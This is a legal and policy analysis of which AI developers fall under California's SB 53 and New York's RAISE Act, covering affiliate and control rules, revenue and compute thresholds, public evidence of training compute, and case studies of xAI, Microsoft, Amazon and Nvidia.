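An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". Neither statute defines control, but the wording closely follows Rule 405 under the federal Securities Act, which defines it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. California's Corporations Code has a similar general definition, and so does the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT. Courts in both states would probably start from these definitions.

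| Relationship to the developer | Does its revenue count? |
|---|---|
| Parent with a majority of the votes | Yes, with that of every other company the parent controls |
| Investor with 25 percent, one board seat and a veto over a sale of the company | Probably not |
| Investor with 25 percent and the right to appoint most of the board | Yes |
| Another business controlled by the developer's controlling founder | Yes |
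| Each parent of a 50–50 joint venture | Uncertain |
| Main cloud supplier or customer, with no say in management | Probably not |

An investor's percentage stake alone is weak evidence of whether it controls a company. An investor with 25 percent has no control if a founder holds the other 75, but the same stake might be enough if the remaining shares are scattered among hundreds of holders who rarely vote. Vetoes are common in venture investing and usually protect the investor against specific events, such as a sale or an issue of new shares. A veto only lets the investor block a decision, but a long enough list of vetoes, covering the budget, the choice of chief executive and the research plan, could leave the founders little to decide alone.

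Steptoe suggests, without giving reasons, that affiliates "potentially" include major investors. That is true of investors who control the company, but not of major investors in general. RAISE's registration rules make private companies name their 5 percent owners but do not call those owners affiliates, which suggests that the legislature did not intend the term to cover every significant owner. A start-up that can afford a training run above 10^26 operations will also often have a big technology company or investment fund among its backers. If those backers' revenue counted automatically, the upper tier would include many of the start-ups that California's committee wanted to spare.

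If a venture capital fund controls both an AI start-up and a software company with $600 million in sales, the two companies are under common control and the start-up is a large frontier developer, even if the fund itself earns only modest fees. The start-up's managers may never have dealt with the software company and may not know its revenue.

A 50–50 joint venture is a hard case because neither parent can direct it alone. New York counts a group acting in concert as one person, so the two parents could together be the person that controls the venture, in which case the revenue of both would count. The argument is weaker in California. The only general definition of "person" that clearly applies there is section 18 of the Labor Code, which covers the whistleblower chapter. It lists associations, organisations, partnerships and companies, but not groups acting in concert.

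The same wording could make two smaller companies with no ownership ties count as one large developer if they share a training run. If each has $300 million in revenue, their combined $600 million might put them over the revenue line in New York, while each would probably remain below it in California.

DIGIT could settle some of this by regulation, since section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the act. It might follow New York's Insurance Law, which the same department administers and which presumes control when someone holds 10 percent of an insurer's voting stock. A similar presumption for AI developers would cover many minority investors in New York who would be left out in California.

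### Could a group restructure to avoid the upper tier?

The definition of a large frontier developer includes affiliates' revenue. The definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates and depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", so the computing power that a group's companies use for training is not combined. This is usually harmless. When the supermarket group buys Larkfield, its shops do not become AI developers, and Larkfield remains the company that must publish the framework and pay any penalty.

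A corporate group might still avoid the threshold by dividing a training run between subsidiaries. One subsidiary could pre-train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another could then apply 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither subsidiary would have used more than 10^26 itself. Unless the second subsidiary must count the first one's compute, a literal reading would make the model a frontier model without making either subsidiary a frontier developer.

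This plan would work poorly in New York, where two subsidiaries following one programme look very much like a group acting in concert. In California, the attorney general would have to argue that the parent trained the model through its subsidiaries, or ask the court to disregard the subsidiaries because they existed only to evade the law. Courts normally respect the separation between companies, so the state would need evidence, which might not be hard to find. If the same engineers used the same chips under a plan that the parent had approved, the parent would struggle to deny that it had trained the model.

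Moving the entire training run into a new subsidiary does not put the developer in the lower tier, because the parent's revenue still counts. The parent has to give up control. Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue wants a frontier model. It pays $400 million for newly issued shares that make up 30 percent of an independent laboratory, and licenses the laboratory's model. The laboratory earns $100 million a year in licence fees. The $400 million is investment, not revenue, so the laboratory is a smaller frontier developer, and the bank has not trained a model. If the bank had instead paid $600 million in licence fees, the laboratory would have become a large frontier developer the next January.

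This arrangement appears lawful under the text of California's law as long as the laboratory really is independent. The bank could not choose the laboratory's chief executive or dictate its training plans, because a contract that gave the bank such powers could amount to control. The arrangement is riskier for both of them in New York. If they designed and paid for the training run together, DIGIT could treat them as a group acting in concert, with combined revenue of more than $20 billion.

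The duties also depend on whether a buyer acquires a developer's shares or only its model. A company whose shares are sold remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" a frontier model, but someone who buys only the model has not trained anything. If the supermarket group had bought only Larkfield's model, the group would apparently owe no duties under either law until it did enough training of its own. Under the June 2025 version of RAISE, a buyer that acquired full rights in a frontier model became the large developer. The current version has no such rule. It requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but only from large frontier developers. Larkfield would still owe a transparency report for a new model, since selling the model makes it available to a third party. It could stay in the lower tier for that year, but if the sale price counted as gross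 revenue and exceeded $500 million, Larkfield would become a large frontier developer the following January.

### Reviews of the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, the first definition should cover models at the frontier, the second developers who are themselves at the frontier, and the third "well-resourced" ones. The department must also align the definitions with any federal definition as far as this fits the law's purposes.

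The third purpose gives the department reason to look beyond revenue. Either funds raised or yearly spending on computing would identify a rich laboratory with few sales. Outsiders would find both figures hard to verify, though a private company's revenue is often no easier to verify. In comments on the working group's draft, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. That warning was mainly about compute, but the $500 million line has a similar problem because it does not rise with inflation or the growth of the AI market.

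California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments on each of the three definitions through an online form. The department said it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026, and it reserved the right to publish them with the commenters' names. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still showed no filing date for the department's first report.

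The September amendments removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust the law's scope starting in 2027. Even with that power, the attorney general could not have extended the law to poorly resourced companies, or to those far behind the frontier, without new legislation.

New York's reviews start a year later. From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act as a whole, not only to the definitions. In the meantime, DIGIT can clarify terms such as control and gross revenues through its rules, but it cannot change the $500 million threshold, which is set by statute. If California's legislature acts on the first report during 2027, the two states' tiers could stop matching before New York finishes its first review.

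## What public evidence can and cannot show

A developer can tell from its training logs and financial accounts whether the laws cover it. Outsiders can read the accounts if the company is publicly traded, but they almost never see the logs. Neither law requires a company to disclose how much compute it used for training, even in the transparency report it must publish because of that amount.

The National Law Review guide to RAISE advises developers to write a memorandum recording their compute assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their connections to New York and any exceptions they rely on. With that memorandum, outsiders could answer nearly every question about whether a company is covered, but the company has no duty to release it, so they have to work from weaker evidence.

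### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration in New York | The company considers itself a large frontier developer, so it believes it meets both tests | Which model crossed the line, and by how much |
| A framework published because SB 53 or RAISE requires it | The same | Whether the company is covered or only being cautious |
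| The company's own compute figure, above 10^26 | The company meets the compute test | Revenue |
| An independent estimate | The company probably does or doesn't meet the compute test | Revenue, and often compute too |
| Silence | Very little | Nearly everything |

Registration ranks first as evidence because a company has good reasons not to register unless it must. Registering would require it to pay a share of DIGIT's costs and, if privately held, to name its 5 percent owners.

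A published framework is harder to interpret, because companies were writing such documents before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, the earliest in September 2023. Besides the leading labs, they include Magic, a start-up that builds coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since joined them. A company could keep that promise without training a large model, so a voluntary framework does not show that the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

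The wording of a company's framework can help show whether the company is a large frontier developer under SB 53. If the company says it is publishing the framework because SB 53 requires it to, it is in effect admitting that it is one, since the law requires a framework only from large frontier developers. It makes no such admission by saying that the framework will meet SB 53 wherever the law applies.

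Both laws require a company's framework to explain how it sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it takes extra precautions. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, but not in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Those three policies would probably not have satisfied either law, which suggests that the companies hadn't written them to comply. But SB 53 was not yet in force, so we can infer little from the omission about how much compute the companies had used.

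A company's own compute figure ranks third only because it doesn't show whether the company meets the revenue test. It is the best public evidence of compute, particularly when it is well above the threshold of 10^26 operations. A figure below the threshold needs more care, because later updates or reinforcement learning left out of the figure could take the total over 10^26. A claim that a new model took ten times the compute of the last one is useful only to someone who knows the earlier total.

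The absence of a published framework is evidence about coverage only when a company has high revenue. A large frontier developer without one is breaking SB 53 and risks a penalty, so if a high-revenue company has none, its lawyers probably believe it isn't covered. They could be wrong, but their view carries some weight because they have seen the company's figures. We can't infer the same about a smaller frontier developer, because it can meet its publishing duty with an ordinary model card, which looks much the same whether or not a law required it.

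### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training compute. It estimates compute from the training hardware or the model's architecture and labels each estimate by its uncertainty. "Confident" estimates should be accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. An estimate settles the compute test only if it differs from 10^26 by more than the factor for its label.

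| Label | Clearly above the line if the estimate exceeds | Clearly below the line if the estimate is under |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Speculative | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

If Epoch AI estimates that a model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and labels the estimate "confident", the true total could still be as low as 7 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. The model is more likely to be above the threshold than below it. That may be enough for a journalist, but a state suing the developer would want the training logs.

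Outside estimates also tend to be too low, because they often leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning. A model estimated at slightly below 10^26 operations is therefore more likely to exceed the threshold than it would appear from the estimate alone.

For closed models released in 2026, Epoch AI often has too little information to estimate training compute. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, and its developer often says how many tokens it was trained on. The leading closed developers publish neither figure. Satellite photographs and power permits can reveal roughly how many chips a data centre holds, but a company divides its chips among several models, experiments and paying customers.

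A company with 100,000 H100s at one site, running at 35 percent utilisation, could train a model on all of them for 90 days, using about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, or on half of them for 60 days, using about 9 × 10^25. An outsider looking at the building could not tell which it had done.

The database is most reliable for open-weight models, many of which are well below the threshold. It is least complete for the closed models most likely to be above the threshold, so a missing entry is no reason to think that a model is small.

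### Why the published counts disagree

In the summer of 2025, when SB 53's revenue threshold was still $100 million, an FAQ about the bill named only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to meet both the revenue and compute thresholds. That October, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that outside analysts put only a few models above the compute threshold. They gave recent models from OpenAI and xAI as examples and expected other major labs to cross the threshold soon.

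These two accounts are compatible because the FAQ counted developers, while Carnegie counted models. Both relied on what outsiders could establish at the time, so neither shows that Anthropic or Google was below the threshold in 2025.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is much harder to reconcile with them, and its own claims are hard to reconcile with each other. It states that no current model meets the threshold, which it calls "several orders of magnitude above" existing training runs, but it also estimates that five to eight companies are covered, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

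The claim about compute was wrong before Newsom signed the bill. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025. By that summer, Epoch AI had counted about thirty models above 10^25, a tenth of that amount.

The count of companies probably comes from a misreading of the revenue test. Brookings treats revenue as a separate trigger, saying that the law covers frontier models and "also" companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If revenue alone were enough, SB 53 would cover thousands of companies, including supermarkets and airlines. If companies also had to meet the compute test and no model met it, the law would cover almost nobody. Starting a training run above the compute threshold is enough for coverage, but unfinished runs at several companies would be an odd explanation for the count if the threshold were really hundreds of times higher than anyone's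 current training.

Other descriptions of the laws contain a milder version of the same mistake. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, defines large frontier developers in New York solely as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins also define them by revenue, but add that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that meet both thresholds.

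The best current count is at least five large frontier developers: OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The count rests on outside estimates of particular models for OpenAI and xAI, and mainly on inference for the other three. Those three have been competing with models above the compute threshold since early 2025, and each can easily afford a training run that large, so it would be surprising if any of them had stayed below it.

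Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all have far more than $500 million in revenue, so each would join the list by starting a single training run above the compute threshold. If all three did, the list would grow from five to eight. Brookings also gives a range of five to eight, although its reasoning doesn't support it. Chinese groups such as Alibaba could push the number higher, depending on how much compute they use and whether the laws apply to them. There is no comparable figure for smaller frontier developers because very few start-ups disclose enough about their training to be counted.

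### New York's register

New York will soon produce much better evidence about large frontier developers. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires DIGIT to "maintain and publish a list" of those that have filed disclosure statements.

DIGIT had not published the names of any covered developers by mid-November 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but neither reports that either company has registered. Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (12 November 2026) reports that the state's announcement did not name any covered company and that the portal requires a login. DIGIT's duty to publish begins with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, but the statute sets no deadline for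 the first list.

DIGIT's guidance is on the Department of Financial Services' website, titled "Information for Frontier Developers". It deals with practical matters. Infobae reports, for example, that a 24-hour warning to the police about an imminent danger does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. The National Law Review adds that anyone registering a company must confirm they have authority to act for it. Neither account mentions guidance on how to count operations or decide who controls a company, the questions a borderline developer most needs answered.

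The list may include more than names. The disclosure statement covers the company's business names, offices, owners and contacts, and the contact details are the only part that section 1428 forbids DIGIT to publish. DIGIT could therefore probably also publish the names of a private company's 5 percent owners, which would help outsiders work out whose revenue counts.

If DIGIT publishes only the names of the developers, a journalist could request the full disclosure statements under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The New York State Senate text exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from that law, but not disclosure statements. The state could still withhold parts of the statements under the law's ordinary exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

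The statute does not require the disclosure statement to include training compute, revenue or the names of the company's models. DIGIT could require these details without new legislation, because under section 1428 the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". For example, it could get a compute figure for every registrant by adding one question to the form.

The list will leave out every smaller frontier developer. A start-up with $450 million in revenue and a model trained with 10^27 operations would not have to register, even if its model were more capable than some listed companies' models.

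It will also miss any large frontier developer that should register and doesn't. The charge for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. That is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a private company might prefer paying it to naming its owners. The attorney general could argue that an unfiled statement is also a required document that the company failed to transmit, so the larger penalties apply. A state spokesperson declined to say how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers.

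The list could also go out of date. A disclosure statement can last two years, and a change in revenue does not require a company to renew it early. A company that registers in December 2026 and then earns only $400 million in 2027 would leave the upper tier in January 2028 but might stay on the list until December 2028.

New York is also setting up an outside evaluator, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will test the safety and security of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Neither task requires counting the operations used to train a model, so the center may do little to identify covered companies that haven't come forward.

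### California

California has no register of the developers SB 53 covers. The Office of Emergency Services knows which large developers have sent it internal-use summaries, but the law does not require it to publish their names. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the state to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. There is likewise no systematic way to identify which companies the law covers, and doing so depends on the same sources.

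Whistleblowers may provide only limited evidence of training compute. SB 53's special protections are limited to employees who work on safety-incident risk, so the engineers who run the training clusters and know how many operations a model took may not qualify.

For large developers, New York's list will partly fill the gap, since a company on it should be in California's upper tier as well.

In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but new definitions alone would not make this possible while the relevant figures stay private. A rule requiring every transparency report to state the model's training compute, which the legislature would have to pass, would do more and would reveal the smaller frontier developers that New York's list leaves out.

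## xAI and its ownership by SpaceX

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build the Grok models, is the clearest case outside the leading labs. It is a large frontier developer in California and will be one in New York when the RAISE Act takes effect. It combined with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025. In February 2026 it merged with SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in a deal worth $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). Its newer name is SpaceXAI, though it still signs some documents as xAI LLC.

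xAI was already above the $500 million revenue threshold before the mergers multiplied the revenue that counts towards it. The mergers mainly affect the list of owners that xAI has to give New York.

### Grok's training compute

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations and rates the estimate "high-precision". It based this on the length of the training run, the chips xAI had available, and statements by xAI and Musk. The dates in the table come from xAI's disclosure about its training data (xAI, 2025).

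| Model | Training began, on or about | Epoch AI's estimate (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | February 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | September 2024 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | September 2024 | About 5 × 10^26 |

Musk has said that pre-training Grok 3 took ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3 × 10^26, which is three times the threshold but about a third less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. The Grok 3 estimate would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. In *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI used its Colossus data centre, which had about 100,000 H100s. A cluster that size could pass the threshold in about a month, and xAI released Grok 3 about five months after starting to train it.

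The Grok 4 estimate is weaker evidence because it depends on the one for Grok 3. Epoch AI scaled up from the Grok 3 run to estimate that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Even so, the estimate leaves a wide margin above the threshold of 10^26 operations. At 35 percent utilisation, that many chip-hours would come to 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and the total would fall below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than about 11 percent of their 16-bit peak.

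xAI gives the same starting date for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which suggests that it built both on the same base model. If it did, Grok 4's legal total includes the base model's pre-training, and the reinforcement learning that xAI added can only push it higher.

xAI's disclosure gives no operation count. It describes datasets of "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" without saying how many parameters the models have. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 560 billion active parameters to reach the line, so an outsider can't settle the question from the disclosure alone.

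Much less is known about the training compute of the models xAI released in 2026, up to Grok 4.7. In July 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so it evidently had no higher estimate for a newer Grok. The newer models can't change xAI's status as a frontier developer, but their compute determines which releases need a transparency report. An update built on the Grok 4 base would already be above the compute threshold, but a small model that xAI trained from scratch might not be.

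### Revenue before and after the mergers

The first public figures for xAI came from SpaceX's IPO prospectus, filed on 20 May 2026. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), a press report on the filing, xAI's revenue, including X, was $2.62 billion in 2024 and $3.2 billion in 2025. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) puts the whole group's 2025 revenue at $18.7 billion.

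| Revenue period | xAI and X | Whole SpaceX group | When this revenue sets the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.62 billion | Not needed to pass the line | 2025, before either law applied |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $18.7 billion | 2026, under SB 53 |
| April to September 2026 | No separate figure | $22.4 billion | 2027, under both laws |

When SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, xAI and X together had more than six times the revenue needed for the upper tier. The merger with SpaceX a month later raised the total nearly sixfold. If Musk already controlled both xAI and SpaceX, SpaceX's revenue counted toward the threshold even before the merger, because companies under common control are affiliates.

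By the same reasoning, if Musk controlled both X and xAI, then xAI and its affiliates were above the $500 million revenue threshold from xAI's first day. Social Media Today cites a figure of $4.4 billion for X's advertising revenue in 2022, the year before xAI began.

It is harder to say whether xAI would have passed $500 million without X. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculates that the AI segment, excluding X's older advertising business, produced 6.7 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. That is about $1.25 billion, but it still includes X's subscriptions and data licensing. The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, points out that the prospectus doesn't separate out Grok subscriptions or the fees developers pay to use xAI's models.

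Social Media Today reports about 1.9 million subscribers to SuperGrok, xAI's paid chatbot service, and 4.4 million to X's premium plans. SuperGrok subscribers would have to pay an average of about $22 a month to bring in $500 million a year. By this rough estimate, xAI may have come close on its own, but the published figures don't prove it. The laws don't require settling the question, because X's revenue also counts toward the $500 million.

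SpaceX's rental income alone would now put xAI in the upper tier. The Innovation Attorney reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, through May 2029, to use the Colossus data centres. At that rate, the rent passes the $500 million threshold in about twelve days, and it counts even though it doesn't come from Grok sales. Renting out the chips does not make SpaceX the developer of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic does the training.

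By the third quarter of 2026, AI had become SpaceX's largest business. The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* reports that the AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion that quarter, including income from Cursor, a coding company SpaceX bought in August. No plausible accounting dispute could bring the group's 2026 revenue below $500 million.

### What xAI has published

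xAI (2025) issued a risk management framework on 20 August 2025, nearly six weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. It updated the document on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and added a statement that the framework "complies with" the California act, which it cites by section number. It also copied out the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

This is nearly an admission that xAI is a large frontier developer. xAI's compute and revenue make it unlikely that the company is voluntarily complying with a law that doesn't bind it.

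The December framework sets two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI also lets employees anonymously report departures from the framework, which corresponds to SB 53's requirement for an internal channel.

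A newer framework by xAI (2026), effective 30 June 2026, mentions neither SB 53 nor RAISE. xAI based it largely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and promises to report incidents as "applicable laws and regulations" require. xAI replaced the two numerical limits with "risk tiers" but doesn't say where one tier ends and the next begins. It also doesn't explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, although both SB 53 and RAISE require a framework to cover this.

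The June document may be meant mainly for Europe, with other material covering California. If it replaces the December version everywhere, dropping the limits looks like a material change, and SB 53 would have required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. The document itself doesn't contain one. It also doesn't mention SB 53, but that is less important because a framework can satisfy the law without citing it.

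xAI's duty to publish transparency reports began with the models it released in 2026, since Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 came out earlier. Each report or model card must include the results of xAI's catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the involvement of any outside evaluators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It is unclear whether xAI has published a complete report for each of its 2026 frontier models. The training-data disclosure in the December document isn't a substitute for these reports, because a different California law, AB 2013, requires that disclosure.

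### Complaints and lawsuits

There appears to be no public complaint or official inquiry about xAI's compliance with SB 53. The nearest thing is Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, which reported in autumn 2025, before the law took effect, that xAI had breached the framework it published that August by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. The report drew on the company's own documents and on AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks AI companies' safety practices. If xAI had departed from its framework in the same way in 2026, it could have faced a civil penalty in California.

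In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over sexualised images made with Grok without the subjects' consent. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records his demand that the company stop the creation and distribution of such images, including child sexual abuse material. In November two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to produce these images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Neither action rests on SB 53 or RAISE. The harm is serious, but it doesn't fit those laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

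xAI has itself gone to court against AB 2013, which makes AI companies publish a summary of their training data. It sued on 29 December 2025, the day before it issued the framework that claims compliance with SB 53. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that it destroys the value of trade secrets, and that it is too vague. CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* reports that a federal judge refused on 5 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company did not immediately comment.

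xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The appeal could affect SB 53 even though xAI isn't challenging that law in the case. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says much depends on how strictly the judges test a law that compels disclosure. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one. A broad free speech ruling for xAI would give every developer an argument against having to publish frameworks and transparency reports. The ruling would not bind federal courts in New York, though they might find it persuasive.

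xAI's other arguments threaten SB 53 less. Developers can redact trade secrets from their SB 53 documents, which weakens any claim that the law destroys them, and a finding that AB 2013 is vague would turn on AB 2013's own wording.

### Who files in New York, and which owners it must name

RAISE requires the large frontier developer to file the disclosure statement, but not the other companies whose revenue counts toward its size. xAI LLC, which issued the June framework, is therefore the natural filer. It would have to list its other business names, including SpaceXAI, and any offices in New York. SpaceX would also have to file only if it trained a frontier model itself. That could happen if the merged group moved the engineers and training runs into the parent company, or if DIGIT treated the two companies as a group acting in concert.

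The ownership rule is awkwardly drafted, and xAI seems to fit both halves of it. Under section 1428, in the New York State Senate's text, the 5 percent list applies if the developer "or the ultimate parent" is privately or closely held. xAI LLC is a private subsidiary, so on a literal reading it must provide that list. But the 50 percent list applies if the ultimate parent is publicly traded, and SpaceX has been listed on Nasdaq under the ticker SPCX since June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Rises After Hours On AI-Driven Revenue Surge*.

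The 50 percent rule is the better reading. Most subsidiaries of listed companies are private, so if a private subsidiary always had to provide the 5 percent list, the clause about publicly traded parents would have almost no effect.

Under the 50 percent rule, xAI would name SpaceX and any person who beneficially owns at least half of xAI through SpaceX. It would name Musk only if his interest is that large. The statute doesn't define beneficial ownership, so it is unclear whether to measure his interest by his share of the company's value or by his votes. These can differ widely when a founder's shares carry extra votes.

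Under the 5 percent rule, xAI would also have to name smaller holders and everyone who had owned 5 percent or more in the previous five years, which could include investors who backed xAI before the merger. xAI probably won't have to identify them, because SpaceX listed on the stock market before the first statements were due, by 1 January 2027.

The text also requires "such owner" to file the 50 percent list without having said who the owner is. SpaceX could read this as requiring the parent to supply the list, even though xAI files the rest of the statement. The safest course is for xAI to attach a list that SpaceX has approved.

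Nothing public shows whether xAI has registered. Musk said in October that SpaceX and Tesla, his electric-car company, had formed special committees to consider a merger, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off*. If the deal gave xAI a new ultimate parent, xAI would probably have to renew its statement early, because section 1428 requires this after any material change to the information filed. The 50 percent rule would still apply as long as the new parent was publicly traded.

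## Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each have annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so any of them would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. All three train their own models. Microsoft and Nvidia have published enough detail to place several of their largest models well below that threshold, but Amazon has published too little about its current models for outsiders to tell whether they exceed it.

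### Microsoft's MAI models

Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, but its Microsoft AI division also trains its own MAI models. In August 2025 the company said it had trained an early one, MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 H100s. At 35 percent utilisation, that many chips would take about 220 days to reach 10^26 operations. A run that long is unlikely, though the chip count alone doesn't rule it out.

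A later technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), gives all the figures needed for the architecture formula. The reasoning model it describes is built on MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for each token. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens, then on another 3.55 trillion, weighted towards code, mathematics and science, to strengthen its reasoning and let it process longer texts.

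6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7.0 × 10^24

This is 7 percent of the threshold. To reach 10^26 on the same data, the model would have needed about 500 billion active parameters.

The hardware method gives nearly the same answer. Microsoft ran the 30-trillion-token stage on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at about 20 percent utilisation. Each GB200 has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. The run lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns, and Microsoft reports that it was productive 90 percent of the time. If the lost hours were the other 10 percent, the run lasted about 510 hours, 459 of them productive.

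8,192 × (459 × 3,600) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.20 ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

The architecture formula gives 6.2 × 10^24 for that stage, within about 10 percent of the other result. Both results rely on Microsoft's own figures. Lockwood's *mai 1*, an engineer's notes on the run, repeats those figures, so it isn't an independent estimate.

Even with more generous counting, the model stays well below the threshold. The table adds one item at a time, using the dimensions in Microsoft's report.

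| What the count includes | Running total (operations) |
|---|---|
| Architecture formula only | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Extra work that grows with text length | About 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory | About 1.0 × 10^25 |
| An earlier 23-billion-parameter model, also trained on 30 trillion tokens | About 1.4 × 10^25 |

The last two rows overstate the case. Microsoft repeated only some of the calculations, and the earlier model was separate and probably doesn't count.

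Reinforcement learning adds to this. Microsoft AI describes training runs of "many thousands of steps", and the published settings allow a rough upper estimate of the compute each step used. At the longest setting, a step trained on at most about 900 million tokens. Microsoft also generated answers that it didn't train on. It first had the model try each problem 16 times and dropped the problem if fewer than 5 percent or more than 80 percent of the answers were right. Otherwise it generated 128 answers. Even if 19 out of 20 problems failed this check, Microsoft would have kept about 30 percent of the generated tokens, assuming answers of similar length.

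If it kept only a quarter, each token used in training would require about 14 operations per active parameter, 6 for the training and 8 for generating four tokens. A full-length step would then require about 4.4 × 10^20 operations, and reaching the threshold would take more than 200,000 such steps. Allowing for the extra work on long texts might reduce that to 140,000. Reinforcement learning could plausibly have doubled the model's total computation but is very unlikely to have multiplied it by 14.

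Microsoft's method also raises the question of whether computation used to train one model counts toward another trained on its outputs, which neither statute addresses. The company trained three specialist versions of the model with reinforcement learning, then used their outputs to train a single combined model. When a long run became unstable, it sometimes went back to an earlier model and trained that on text the unstable one had produced. In both cases, reinforcement learning shaped the final model through text, but the final model did not keep the parameters that reinforcement learning had adjusted. A developer could argue that this computation was used to train other models. A regulator could reply that it was still "for" the final model's training, even though its effects passed through text. The regulator's argument seems stronger when one company does all of this under one plan.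 MAI-Thinking-1 is below the threshold either way, but a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations before adding this computation might exceed it if the computation counts.

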